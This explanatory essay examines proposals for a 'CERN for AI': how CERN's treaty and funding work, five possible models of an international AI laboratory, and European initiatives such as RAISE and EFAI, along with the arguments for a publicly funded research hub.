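# Five models of an international AI research laboratory

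## CERN and the five things people mean by a CERN for AI

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed international institution for artificial intelligence (AI) that several states would fund and run together. The name refers to CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, a particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded by treaty in the 1950s and still fund jointly. Scientists, think tanks and politicians have called for a CERN for AI since 2017, and the President of the European Commission adopted the phrase in 2025, but they mean very different institutions by it. Some want a laboratory that does basic research and publishes all of it. Others want a guarded facility that builds the world's most capable AI systems and prevents anyone from copying them. Still others propose a safety institute, a shared supercomputer or a body that writes rules.

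These proposals have little in common except the comparison with CERN, so it helps to know what CERN is and what its terms of membership are.

### How CERN works

By the end of the Second World War, European science had lost its lead, many physicists had left for the United States, and the machines that nuclear physics needed were growing too expensive for one country. A few scientists, including Pierre Auger in France, Edoardo Amaldi in Italy and Niels Bohr in Denmark, thought a shared laboratory could help with all three problems. According to CERN's *Where did it all begin?*, the founders wanted to stop the brain drain and help unite post-war Europe.

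The diplomacy to found CERN took almost five years. CERN's own chronology, *1954*, begins in December 1949, when the French physicist Louis de Broglie put the first official proposal to a conference in Lausanne. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed a resolution at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, that allowed it to help set up regional laboratories. Eleven countries agreed to form a provisional council in February 1952, and the initials of its French name became the acronym CERN. The council chose Geneva that October, and the canton's voters approved the site in June 1953. Twelve states then signed the founding treaty: Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia. The treaty came into force on 29 September 1954, after France and West Germany had ratified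 it.

Konrad Seifert gives a less tidy account, in which Amaldi did most of the work while de Broglie lent his famous name, and the Americans backed the plan because a shared laboratory without reactors would tie West Germany into Europe and slow French work on a bomb. Seifert calls his essay a patchwork of inferences from about twenty hours of research, so it is weak evidence. One detail does match the treaty, which does not include reactors among the things CERN may build.

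Most of what people admire about CERN comes from a few articles of its founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953). Under Article II, CERN does research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", has no concern with military work, and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The same article limits CERN to running particle accelerators, with their equipment and the necessary buildings, and to cooperation outside the laboratory, such as theoretical work, training and exchanges of scientists.

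A Council of the member states governs CERN. Each state sends up to two delegates and has one vote. A simple majority settles ordinary questions, but budgets and new programmes need two thirds, and admitting a new member needs the consent of every existing one. A state that falls about two years behind with its payments loses its vote unless the Council excuses it. The Council appoints a Director-General to run the laboratory. Staff may not take instructions from any government, and each member state undertakes not to influence them in their duties.

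Each member's contribution depends on its national income, averaged over three years, and the Council resets the scale periodically. For 2026 CERN puts Germany's share at 20.4%, the United Kingdom's at 15.1% and France's at 13.0%, out of a total of about 1.23 billion Swiss francs. Estonia pays 0.17%, or roughly two million francs. Germany contributes some 120 times as much as Estonia, but each has one vote on the Council. Large states have accepted this for seventy years, which is perhaps surprising, and their reasons matter to anyone who wants to copy the arrangement for a technology that involves more money and power.

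Part of the answer is that membership requires less than it seems to. A state must take part in at least one of the basic programmes, but it chooses which programmes to join and pays only for those. Members also promise to ease the exchange of people and scientific information, though a state may withhold information if it considers that sharing it would harm its security. CERN's members pooled the branch of nuclear science that had the fewest secrets, without ever pooling their nuclear secrets.

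They also watch what they get back, even though CERN is devoted to pure science. CERN buys a good deal of equipment, and its *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* defines each member's "return coefficient" as its share of the value of supply contracts divided by its share of the budget. A member with a coefficient below 1.00 counts as "poorly balanced". On the 2026 scale of contributions, Germany would need about a fifth of the contracts to count as well balanced.

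CERN's membership has grown from the original twelve. CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 full members, most recently Estonia in 2024 and Slovenia in 2025, and eleven associates, including Brazil, India, Pakistan, Türkiye and Ukraine. The United States and Japan are observers for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main machine. China and Iran have cooperation agreements. More than 600 institutes and universities use the facilities. Participation still has political limits. In March 2022 the Council suspended the observer status of the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international centre in Russia.

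In 2012, CERN's scientists announced its best-known result, the discovery of the Higgs boson, which is associated with the mass of other particles. The World Wide Web also began there, as a by-product. The next step is the Future Circular Collider, a ring of nearly 91 kilometres that would start work in the 2040s. Swissinfo's *CERN’s next giant leap is a machine that could unlock the universe* puts the construction cost at 15 billion francs, and CERN has yet to secure the money.

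### Why it succeeded, according to CAIRNE

The most explicit attempt to turn this history into a recipe comes from CAIRNE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe. Writing in Science Business, Hoos and Irgens, the chair and deputy chair of its board, list six attributes to which CAIRNE credits CERN's success:

1. A treaty between governments established it, which gives it political legitimacy and financial stability.
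2. It is independent of industry, of individual states and of single organisations such as the European Commission, and its funding is purely public.
3. Each member appoints a scientific and a political delegate to the governing body, so that ambition and political reality are both in the room.
4. Its funding is large, stable and long-term because the treaty binds the members, and projects can run for decades.
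5. It brings talent, money and equipment together in one place and so reaches a critical mass.
6. Scientists come from all over Europe for a time and then go home, taking what they have learned to their own institutions and companies.

Most of this matches the treaty, but two points need qualifying. The Convention entitles each state to two delegates without requiring that one be a scientist, so the mixed delegation is a custom at most. Funding doesn't have to be public either, since the Director-General may accept gifts if any conditions attached to them are consistent with CERN's purposes. Slashdot's *Ex-Google CEO Funds AI Research at Europe's Top Physics Hub CERN*, which relays a Bloomberg report, describes a donation from the Schmidts. Charlotte Warakaulle, CERN's director of international relations, regards it as the first private money for pure research there. She also mentioned private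 investment as a possible source of funding for the next collider.

CERN's stability has exceptions too. Yugoslavia left in 1961, and Spain left in 1969 and came back in 1983. A treaty makes it awkward to stop paying, which is valuable, but it did not keep either country in. CERN also concentrates its machines much more than its science. It spends much of its budget on building accelerators and pays only part of the cost of the experiments. Funding agencies in member and non-member countries also finance the experiments and run them with their own institutes. Somebody designing an AI laboratory could read that as an argument for either of two different institutions, one big site or one big computer that people use remotely.

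A deeper problem with the recipe is that it is drawn from one success. Hoos and Irgens do not compare CERN with treaty organisations that had the same features and did badly, so it is hard to tell which of the six attributes contributed to CERN's success. They also present the founding as Europe gaining control of atomic technology for the sake of its sovereignty. The founders may well have hoped for that, but the treaty they wrote limited CERN to accelerators and fundamental research and left reactors and weapons to the national programmes. Any sovereignty CERN gave its members therefore came indirectly, through trained people and scientific standing, whereas many of the proposals for AI aim for sovereignty directly.

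### What an AI laboratory would have to share

An AI laboratory may produce AI models as well as the data and papers that a particle-physics laboratory produces. Explaining why this difference matters requires a few terms.

An AI model is in practice a very large collection of numbers, the *model weights*. Developers find these numbers by training, which means running the model over enormous quantities of data and adjusting the weights little by little until its output improves. Training takes *compute*, or processing power, mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. Using the finished model also takes compute, though far less per answer than training did. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. That level rises as the field advances, so a laboratory that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying compute rather than pay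 once for a single big machine.

A thief would want a model's weights because anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. Some developers give the weights away. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* explains that users can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. The developer can then no longer withdraw the model or control what people do with it. *Structured access* is a middle course between giving away the weights and keeping the model secret. The developer keeps the weights, and outsiders study or use the model under set conditions, for example by sending it questions through a monitored interface.

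These distinctions strain the CERN comparison, because a laboratory that built frontier models could not adopt Article II of the CERN Convention unchanged. A single sentence of that article bans military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. The two requirements are compatible in high-energy physics, because an army has little use for a measurement of the Higgs boson. They conflict for a frontier model, which is a general-purpose tool. A laboratory that published the weights would be supplying every military in the world, whatever its charter said about military work. If it withheld them, it would have to drop the duty to publish, at least for its main product.

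CERN does AI work of its own, which is unrelated to the proposals for a CERN for AI. In October 2026 it announced a partnership with the French company Mistral to build Flare, a model that would learn from billions of simulated particle collisions and take over some of the work of identifying particles.

### How the phrase spread

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus first publicly suggested a CERN for AI at the AI for Good summit in Geneva in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). He wanted ambitious basic research whose results everyone would share.

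Meanwhile, European researchers worried that their continent, though good at large scientific collaborations, had not managed one in AI. From 2018 they organised around two open letters. One proposed ELLIS, the European Lab for Learning and Intelligent Systems, and the other proposed the confederation then called CLAIRE and now called CAIRNE. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) treats both letters as separate from the call for a CERN for AI, which it credits to "a single advocate", Marcus. Hoos and Irgens, however, write that thousands of European scientists and technologists have been calling for a CERN for AI for nearly ten years. Both accounts are probably partly right, because the researchers seem to have wanted a big European laboratory independently of Marcus, and at some point his phrase became the name for it.

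In 2023 the phrase spread to people with a different worry, the danger from AI itself. For June 2023 alone, CLAIRE's *CERN for AI*, a web page that collects press coverage, lists a report by the Tony Blair Institute, an article by Marcus on two models of AI oversight, an FAQ on catastrophic risks by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and an item on Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister. It also lists a letter to the Financial Times under the heading "Talk of a Cern for AI is just rhetoric". The list shows only that people were using the phrase, but it puts research policy and catastrophic risk under the same label within a single month.

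By the following summer, the comparison with CERN was being used for entirely different proposals. On 5 July 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), which describes a CERN for AI as a single facility where all frontier models are trained. Thirteen days later Ursula von der Leyen, seeking a second term as President of the European Commission, put forward her political guidelines. According to the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, they proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources in a similar way to CERN. This proposal did not involve restricting training runs.

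Von der Leyen went further at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and spoke of replicating CERN's success. The Commission has since applied the comparison to its AI gigafactories, a planned set of very large data centres, and to a bundle of research grants. Hoos and Irgens object that neither resembles CERN in any important respect, and accuse the Commission of playing with words. By their own list, they have a case, since a Commission programme has no treaty of its own and is not independent of the Commission. The Commission does not seem to insist on the likeness. When reporters for Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* asked about a role for Switzerland, which hosts CERN, a spokeswoman answered that the initiative was normally for EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic.

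### Attempts to sort the proposals

Several people have tried to clear up the confusion. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on how governments might use their control over chips, distinguishes versions of the idea by technical objective. In the most general version, the institution would provide computing resources for any large AI research project. A "CERN for Frontier AI" would train frontier models, safely and for broad benefit. A "CERN for AI for Good" would work on public goods such as clean energy and medical research, and a "CERN for AI Safety" would work on understanding and controlling the behaviour of AI systems. This is a useful start, but the categories overlap, since clean-energy research might need a frontier model and safety research almost certainly needs access to one.

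GCSP instead posed questions in its announcement of a public debate. Should the institution train frontier AI, build socially useful applications or do fundamental research? Should it be one facility, a distributed network or a funding mechanism? And who should belong? Each question can be answered independently, so many different institutions are possible. One of the speakers came from the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank that has reportedly catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects under the label. It sorts them into four kinds: a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international safety institute that tests models, a means of making Europe competitive in compute, and a joint project to build frontier models.

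*Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI*, published in August 2025 by the American research organisation RAND, reviews CERN's history, finds numerous overlapping and competing descriptions of what a CERN for AI would do, and identifies five concepts that capture different aspects of what other scholars have imagined. To compare them, RAND proposes Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that companies use to judge how attractive an industry is by looking at five pressures: rivalry among existing firms, the ease of entry for new ones, the availability of substitutes, the bargaining power of suppliers and the bargaining power of customers. RAND hopes that applying this tool to the five concepts will help to show which might deliver the greatest value and what coordination and implementation problems stand in the way.

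The tool is an unusual choice for a public institution, but it has some appeal because it covers suppliers and substitutes, which an enthusiast for international science could easily forget. For example (this is an illustration, not a RAND finding), the suppliers of a laboratory that trains frontier models are the handful of firms that make advanced chips, and they can set their own prices or sell to someone else first. Its substitutes are the commercial models that member states can already rent. But the tool is meant for industries that sell things, and a laboratory that gives away its findings may look weak on all five forces and still be a good use of public money. None of the forces deals directly with theft of model weights or mistrust between governments, which may be the main problem for some of these institutions.

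### Five models

It seems best to compare the proposals by what the laboratory would produce, which gives five models. RAND also has five concepts, but they are a separate division, made up of dimensions of other scholars' visions and used to support a judgement about value.

The *research hub* does fundamental AI research and publishes it. This is what Marcus had in mind, and it is the closest of the five to the real CERN. A variant uses AI to help the other sciences. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), an intergovernmental organisation like CERN, argues for this variant in *A European strategy for AI in science* (2025), which offers the experience of CERN, EMBL and two sister organisations in astronomy and materials science as a foundation for a shared European programme.

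The *safety body* studies how to make AI safe and tests models for danger. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, reports the argument that because CERN has brought countries together to fund science on a scale none could reach alone, a similar institution might do the same for AI safety. The safety body's testing role has no equivalent at CERN, which has never had to examine somebody else's product.

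In the *compute pool*, members share machines, and sometimes models, that none could afford alone. The general-purpose version in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and the EU's gigafactories are both examples. A pool does not need its own research programme. In this respect it resembles the part of CERN that builds an accelerator and lets visiting teams run the experiments.

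The *standards setter* defines tests, limits and norms that others are expected to follow. It fits the name least well, since CERN regulates nobody, and the usual precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues nuclear safety standards and carries out inspections. For this reason, the Future of Life Institute's piece describes two institutions. One is a CERN for AI that trains the models. The other is an agency that monitors and verifies, backed by restrictions on chip imports so that only countries with a verifiable commitment to safe practices could build up large amounts of compute. Others use the term more loosely to cover both roles. Swissinfo's article on the European plans describes a CERN for AI that would do research and also set new standards in machine learning and the ethical governance of AI. The model belongs on the list because people expect a CERN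 for AI to set standards, even if a laboratory is an odd place to do it.

The *joint developer* builds frontier models on behalf of its members, and it comes in two politically very different forms. The first is a single project for the whole world, or something near it. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, proposes merging frontier AI efforts into one project that would be highly secure, safe and transparent. The second is a coalition of countries that builds its own models to compete with the leading companies. Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* is an institutional blueprint for a European version, which would aim to build AI that people can trust. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) has a similar plan for "bridge powers", mid-sized countries that could keep their sovereignty and gain a voice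 in AI governance by acting together. It cites both CERN and Airbus as precedents, but a coalition competing with American and Chinese companies would have to behave much more like Airbus, which sells aeroplanes and guards its designs.

### Three questions to ask of any proposal

Real proposals seldom fit one model exactly, and their titles do not help much in identifying the closest one. Three questions usually do: what does the institution produce, who may use it, and what must members give up?

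CERN produces knowledge about particles and builds the machines needed to get it. Anyone may use the published results. Members contribute money and give up the right to direct the staff, but they keep their secrets, military programmes and national laboratories.

The question about the product separates a compute pool from a joint developer. From outside, both could look like a very large building full of chips. A pool sells or allots hours on the machines, and a hundred teams may each train a modest model there. A joint developer uses nearly all the hours to train one model, so somebody has to decide what that model will be and turn other teams away. Some plans fall between the two. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, proposes a laboratory that would do research, train large models like those already on the market and bring in revenue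 from applied work, which makes it a joint developer with a research hub attached.

Almost every proposal promises to share something, but words like "open" and "shared" don't specify who may use it. A research hub publishes its findings to the whole world and cannot then control who reads them. A compute pool has a fixed number of hours, and if members paid for them, they will expect priority. A safety body can publish a method for testing models without much worry, but a detailed account of how to get dangerous help out of a particular model should go to the model's developer and a few governments first. A joint developer has to choose between releasing weights and offering structured access, and that decision largely determines what it can promise non-members.

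Proposals tend to address last what members would give up, and this is often the most revealing part. Members always contribute money, but the amounts vary widely. Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment* estimates that a world-class AI developer would need €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. That is about eight or nine times as much per year as all of CERN's members pay together. A research hub or a safety body could do useful work on a CERN-sized budget or a smaller one, but on these figures a joint developer could not.

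Membership also requires concessions other than money. Members of a safety body have to let outsiders examine their companies' models, a kind of disclosure that CERN's security exemption allows a state to refuse. Members of a standards setter give up some freedom to make their own rules, and some secrecy if there are inspections. The two forms of the joint developer differ most sharply in these concessions. Members of a coalition have to contribute money and agree on what to build, but they can still back their own companies. A single worldwide project requires the leading countries to stop training frontier models anywhere else. No member of CERN has ever had to accept a condition like that. The Convention says only that the laboratories should try to avoid duplicating work already going on in the member states.

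| Model | What it produces | Who may use it | What members give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research hub | Published findings, trained researchers | Anyone | Money, and any head start from the results |
| Safety body | Safety methods, test results | Anyone for methods; developers and governments for sensitive findings | Money, and some secrecy about models |
| Compute pool | Computing time, sometimes models | Mainly researchers and firms in member states | Money, and sole control of the machines |
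| Standards setter | Tests, limits and norms | Governments and developers | Some freedom to make their own rules |
| Joint developer | Frontier models | Members first; others by structured access or open weights | A great deal of money; in the worldwide form, their own frontier projects |

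## The research hub: open fundamental research

The research hub, which does basic AI research and publishes it, is the oldest of the five models. It is also the easiest to join, since members keep their own companies, secrets and laboratories.

### Three designs

Marcus argued in the New York Times in July 2017 that neither university laboratories nor companies were suited to AI's hardest problems. A university laboratory was too small to build a machine that could read, because reading needs many components and no single group could make them all. Companies had the people and the money but used them on narrower problems with a quicker return, such as placing advertisements. Marcus envied high-energy physicists, who had thousands of colleagues, billions in funding and a clear target. He proposed an international mission to teach machines to read, with results that would belong to everyone.

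This was wrong as a forecast about companies. Within about five years, they had spent enough on language models to build systems that can answer questions about almost any text, although Marcus denies that the systems understand it. The mistake still matters because people now use the same argument to justify hubs for other neglected problems, which companies may eventually work on too.

The 2018 plan from CLAIRE, now called CAIRNE, had a less definite target. It would connect Europe's existing laboratories in a network around a new central site, with computing on the scale of a large technology company. Scientists would work at the site for limited periods and then return home. This rotation addresses smaller countries' worry that a leading laboratory will take their best people and keep them.

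The most detailed design is American. *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues, May 2022) took up a recommendation from a US government commission and proposed a Multilateral AI Research Institute at an American university. The group, mostly from Stanford, wanted a permanent laboratory for basic research, applied research and the study of AI governance. The United States would pay the start-up costs, and other member governments would share later costs.

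Under this plan, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the American agency that funds basic research, would sign a cooperative agreement with the institute. The agency would oversee the work and review it every year, but it would own none of the facilities and would leave hiring largely to the institute. Member governments would negotiate a founding agreement that sets the research agenda and default terms for data sharing, intellectual property and research security. Korean and French teams, for example, could then start a project without first negotiating those terms themselves. Because many employers cannot spare a good researcher for long, visitors would come for short residencies, workshops and conferences, modeled on those at the Banff International Research Station in Canada.

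Zhang and colleagues credit CERN with strengthening its members' industries and economies, but say they have something smaller in mind. They treat the NSF's AI institutes, which each receive up to $4 million a year, as a precedent. Their plan also differs from Marcus's in whom it is meant to benefit. Only "like-minded" countries could join, and one stated aim is to reinforce American leadership. Anyone could presumably still read most of the institute's basic research.

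### RAISE

Europe's first official attempt at a hub was RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. It grew out of von der Leyen's promise of a European AI Research Council, which the Commission took up again in February 2025 in *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*. The European Office of Cyprus's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’* reports that two commissioners launched the pilot in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025. They presented it as a virtual institute that would bring together resources for developing AI and for using it in science, in areas such as cancer treatment and earthquake prediction. CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* describes a distributed network with €107 million from the EU research programme Horizon Europe, which is about what CERN's members pay in a month.

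The Centre for Future Generations had asked for something more ambitious before the launch, in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*. It identified fragmentation as the problem: European universities train excellent people, who then leave for Silicon Valley, London or Beijing because the computing and the colleagues are there. It wanted RAISE to have a central site with its own research teams and agenda, alongside a dispersed set of projects run by programme directors who were free to assemble teams quickly. It also wanted RAISE to stand outside the Commission's structure, perhaps as a joint undertaking (a separate legal body for EU partnerships), so that it could pay competitive wages. The version the Commission launched looks more or less like the dispersed part of this proposal.

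Hoos and Irgens are right that a bundle of research grants is not a CERN, but that matters for the science only if gathering people in one place matters. A virtual institute has practical advantages, since nobody has to fight over the host city, the scientists keep their jobs and work can start at once. A chemist who wants to use AI to look for catalysts may well gain more from a grant and some computing time at home than from two years in another country.

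### The European Future AI Initiative

A much larger attempt began in Paris on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's communiqué, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), lists seven states behind the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI): Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. They and the European Commission intend to pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory.

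Libnanews gives the fullest account of the structure. The states are preparing a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a legal form under EU law, to hold the computing capacity they contribute. The laboratory will be a separate non-profit European company with the consortium as its shareholder. It will hire the researchers, pick the projects and divide the computing among them. An advisory committee of scientists and entrepreneurs, serving in a personal capacity, will help choose the leadership, the first research topics and the rules for allocating public resources. One member, Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck network, was among the founders of ELLIS, which links the committee to the open letters of 2018.

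The French presidency values the first phase at more than €1 billion, of which private partners have pledged about €800 million over five years. The founding partners include AMD, the American chip maker, and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl. They will contribute a mixture of funding, computing time and engineering help, but the communiqué does not give each company's share or the amount of cash. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI*, a Polish account, attributes the whole €800 million to AMD and Schwarz Digits, whereas Libnanews attributes it to the private partners in general. If the billion covers the same five years, EFAI will have a little over €200 million a year in cash and in-kind contributions, or about a sixth of CERN's budget.

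The seven states are also studying whether to set aside 100 million hours a year for five years on graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. This equals about 11,400 processors running continuously. Meta reported using about 31 million processor-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, a leading open-weight model of mid-2024. On similar machines, EFAI could train about three models of that size a year if it did nothing else. If fifty teams shared the hours equally, each would have constant use of about 230 processors, which is generous by university standards.

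Both calculations wrongly treat all processor-hours as equally useful. A large training run needs thousands of processors wired closely together, but the launch document does not specify which sites will supply the hours or how the states will split them. Eleven thousand processors spread across seven countries would suit many small experiments but not a large training run.

EFAI plans research on models of the physical world, which predict how a scene will change after an action, and on learning methods, simulation and tools to speed up science. Little of this concerns chatbots. The founders want to fund work that is too big for a university team and too far from a product for many investors. Press descriptions of the project vary. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* mentions frontier models and less reliance on American and Chinese providers,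 while Hürriyet Daily News, in *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026), mentions only new start-ups. The aims and budget fit a research hub better than a joint developer. France, Germany and the Commission had earlier announced a European *Frontier* AI Initiative, also a public-private non-profit, which was due to start in the first quarter of 2026. It looks like a forerunner of EFAI, and if it was, replacing "Frontier" in the name was probably realistic.

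The biggest gap is in the publication rules. The founders promise open science but also expect companies to form around some of the results. They have set no licences for findings, models or weights, so universities and firms outside the project cannot yet tell what they will be able to reuse. Operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027.

The design only partly matches CAIRNE's six attributes. EFAI has no treaty. The states apply to the Commission, which can set up the consortium by decision, and this should be much quicker than the diplomacy that produced CERN. Public bodies will own the laboratory, but companies supply most of the announced value, which conflicts with CAIRNE's insistence on purely public funding. Scientists have a say through the advisory committee, though they do not sit as national delegates. The pledges last five years, far less than the decades over which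 particle physicists plan. A single employer should bring talent together even if the computing is spread across Europe. Whether visitors will come for a time and take their knowledge home depends on employment contracts that have not yet been written.

The reliance on companies is more of a concern than the missing treaty. AMD also supplies public machines of the kind the states might contribute. In *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer* (2026), Lilly describes a €388 million supercomputer for Finland, due in the second half of 2027, that will run on AMD processors. COTS Journal's *AMD and the French Government Announce Plans to Advance AI Innovation* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company also announced plans with the French government involving Alice Recoque, a large public supercomputer. AMD has a commercial interest in getting Europe's best researchers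 to write software for its chips rather than Nvidia's. That interest need not harm the research, and it may explain the large pledge. But when a laboratory's donor also sells the machines, someone with no stake in the decision should choose what to buy.

### Do markets underfund fundamental AI research?

The usual argument for a hub begins with public goods, which one person can use without leaving less for others and from which the producer cannot easily exclude anyone. A published training method fits this definition well. A firm that pays to develop one captures only part of the benefit, so firms will do less of this research than would be worth doing.

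AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a favourite example. A 2025 document from the Council of the EU notes that its creators won a Nobel Prize and that two million researchers use it, and credits the achievement to a collaboration with EMBL, which supplied high-quality experimental data. A company would be unlikely to collect such data for decades and then give them away. But a company, Google DeepMind, did the AI research. Researchers at Google also invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. So firms do sometimes pay for fundamental work and share it, at least while it suits them. The leading firms have since become much more secretive about their methods.

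Investors have also funded work on one of EFAI's own topics. AMI Labs, a Paris company founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, builds models of the physical world. IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.03 billion in its first round, with backing from Nvidia, Samsung and Toyota Ventures, when it employed about a dozen researchers. That is about as much for a single start-up as for the whole first phase of EFAI. Investors do not seem to find this research too remote, whatever other problems the market for it has.

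A defender of the hub can answer that markets underfund certain kinds of result, whatever the topic. AMI Labs owes its investors a return and can stop publishing when it likes. Failed experiments, careful replications, shared data sets and explanations of why a familiar method works are widely useful but rarely profitable. The Centre for Future Generations adds, in *Frontier AI initiative*, that a non-profit escapes the commercial pressure to "release or perish" and can try riskier ideas. This seems right, but it gives a hub a strong claim on public money only if the hub produces what companies leave out. The claim would be weak if the hub pursued the same breakthroughs as AMI Labs, starting later and governed by a committee.

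### Does it cost more than universities can pay?

This is the easiest part of the argument to support. The United States produced 59 advanced models in 2025, China 35 and Europe, including the United Kingdom, two, according to Stanford's annual count, as reported in RTVE's *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial* (2026). Europe has only about 5% of the world's computing capacity. The Centre for Future Generations says the cost of developing a frontier model is multiplying by 3.5 each year, and cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train one.

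These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because a hub cannot afford a frontier model either. Suppose its budget stays flat for five years while the cost of a frontier model keeps growing 3.5-fold annually. In the fifth year, the budget would cover a share of a training run about 150 times smaller than in the first. Cost growth will surely slow before then, since hardly anyone could pay for it, but a fixed five-year pledge would still cover a smaller share each year.

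A better argument concerns mid-sized research. Some behaviours of AI models appear only when the models are fairly large, and a theory of learning that holds for tiny models may fail for big ones. A university group with a few dozen processors cannot test either possibility. A hub with several thousand processors in one building could, and could let outsiders repeat the tests, while staying well behind the frontier. On this argument, the hub's value depends less on total processor-hours than on how many processors it can use at once, which EFAI has left open.

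### Do people need to be in one place?

Zhang and colleagues think so, because people who do not already know each other form new partnerships mostly by meeting in person, often by accident, and because a physical centre makes it possible to build secure shared computing. The Centre for Future Generations notes that the leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all combined huge computing resources with dense groups of excellent researchers, as did DeepSeek, the Chinese developer known for its frugality. But these companies also had a great deal of money, and managers who could tell everyone to work on the same thing, so it is hard to know how much of their success came from sharing a building.

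Some of the evidence that Zhang and colleagues bring for international research favours networks. They cite a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of publications from 2010 to 2019, in which papers with authors from four or more countries were the most likely to be highly cited, followed by papers from three countries and then two. Most of these authors presumably never left their own universities. Strong groups also find foreign partners more easily, so the collaboration may not have caused the citations. Zhang and colleagues also cite LIGO, the search for gravitational waves, in which more than 1,000 scientists from 18 countries have worked on data and detection techniques without all having to move to the particular places where the detectors had to be. When the Stanford group compared legal forms for the institute, it found little systematic evidence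 on how well research centres of each kind had performed.

A more recent case is Finland, where Peter Sarlin, who sold the AI company Silo AI to AMD in 2024, has since paid for 13 AI professorships and supported the Finnish institute of the ELLIS network. In an interview in Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), Sarlin said the institute had 52 professors and about 500 people including their research teams. He still expects the people Finland trains to leave unless the country can offer large AI projects. This is an argument for big projects, and these could be at one hub or several. Germany is trying both approaches. It is a founder of EFAI, and its innovation agency SPRIND is holding a €125 million competition, described in Kooperation international's *European Sovereignty in AI*, to create three rival frontier laboratories.

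Lahlou (2025) wants to bring European AI research under one banner and a single governance structure so that it reaches critical mass. This does not strictly require one building. People working together on a single large experiment probably do better at a shared site, but for a hub's other work, the case for sharing a site rests mostly on plausible anecdotes.

### Salaries, instruments and free riders

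A hub has to hire from the same pool as companies that can pay several times a professor's salary. EFAI's legal form should help, since a company can set its own pay. Its budget may not, because any part of it pledged as computing time can't be used for salaries. For illustration, 200 researchers at €500,000 each, including overheads, would cost €100 million a year, or €500 million over five years. The founders have not said whether the pledges include that much cash.

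Supporters reply that researchers also care about freedom, good colleagues and the right to publish. Sarlin's professorships offer some support for this, since they attracted applicants from Harvard, Oxford and Cambridge. But those applicants were already academics, so their interest does not show that a hub could win staff back from OpenAI. Speed may matter as well as money. SPRIND's Jano Costard told Euronews (2026) that public funding must become faster and less cumbersome if Europe wants to keep its best people.

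CERN's users depend on it because nobody else has a Large Hadron Collider, which occupies a 27-kilometre tunnel. An AI hub's users would not depend on it in this way, because anyone with money can buy or rent processors, and each generation is out of date within a few years. A member state that grew unhappy with the hub could withdraw its contribution and buy its own machines.

The best reply is to look for a different instrument. Lahlou regards data as the real asset in AI, and the history of AlphaFold supports that view. A hub could also train a medium-sized model and release the weights, the training data, the intermediate versions and the record of what failed. Companies have good commercial reasons to keep most of this private, but researchers everywhere could use it, much as biologists use EMBL's data. If this approach is right, EMBL may be a better precedent than CERN, and careful,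 routine, permanent maintenance matters more than having the biggest machine.

A remaining problem is that published AI methods can quickly become products. A measurement of the Higgs boson has no commercial use, so CERN's members lose nothing when others read about it. But developers can adopt a better way of training models within months, and whoever owns the most processors stands to gain the most from it. European taxpayers might find that they had paid to improve American and Chinese models. Marcus would not mind, since he intended the results for everyone, and members would still keep trained people and any local start-ups. The problem is more serious for EFAI, whose founders advertise *sovereign* research. Giving better methods to foreign suppliers does little to reduce dependence on them, but a licence that reserved the results for members would not be open science. At some point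 the founders will have to choose between openness and sovereignty, either overall or topic by topic.

### A discovery that helps an adversary

Suppose the hub's researchers publish a training method in 2029 that halves the computing power needed to reach any given level of capability. Every developer who reads the paper benefits, including any working for a hostile state.

Publishing a method that halves everyone's costs can do harm even if nobody's relative position changes, because some dangers depend on absolute capability. For example, more groups could afford a model that helps them break into a power company's network. Relative positions may also change. If export controls keep a state from buying enough advanced chips, computing is its bottleneck, so it may gain more from the method than a state that has plenty.

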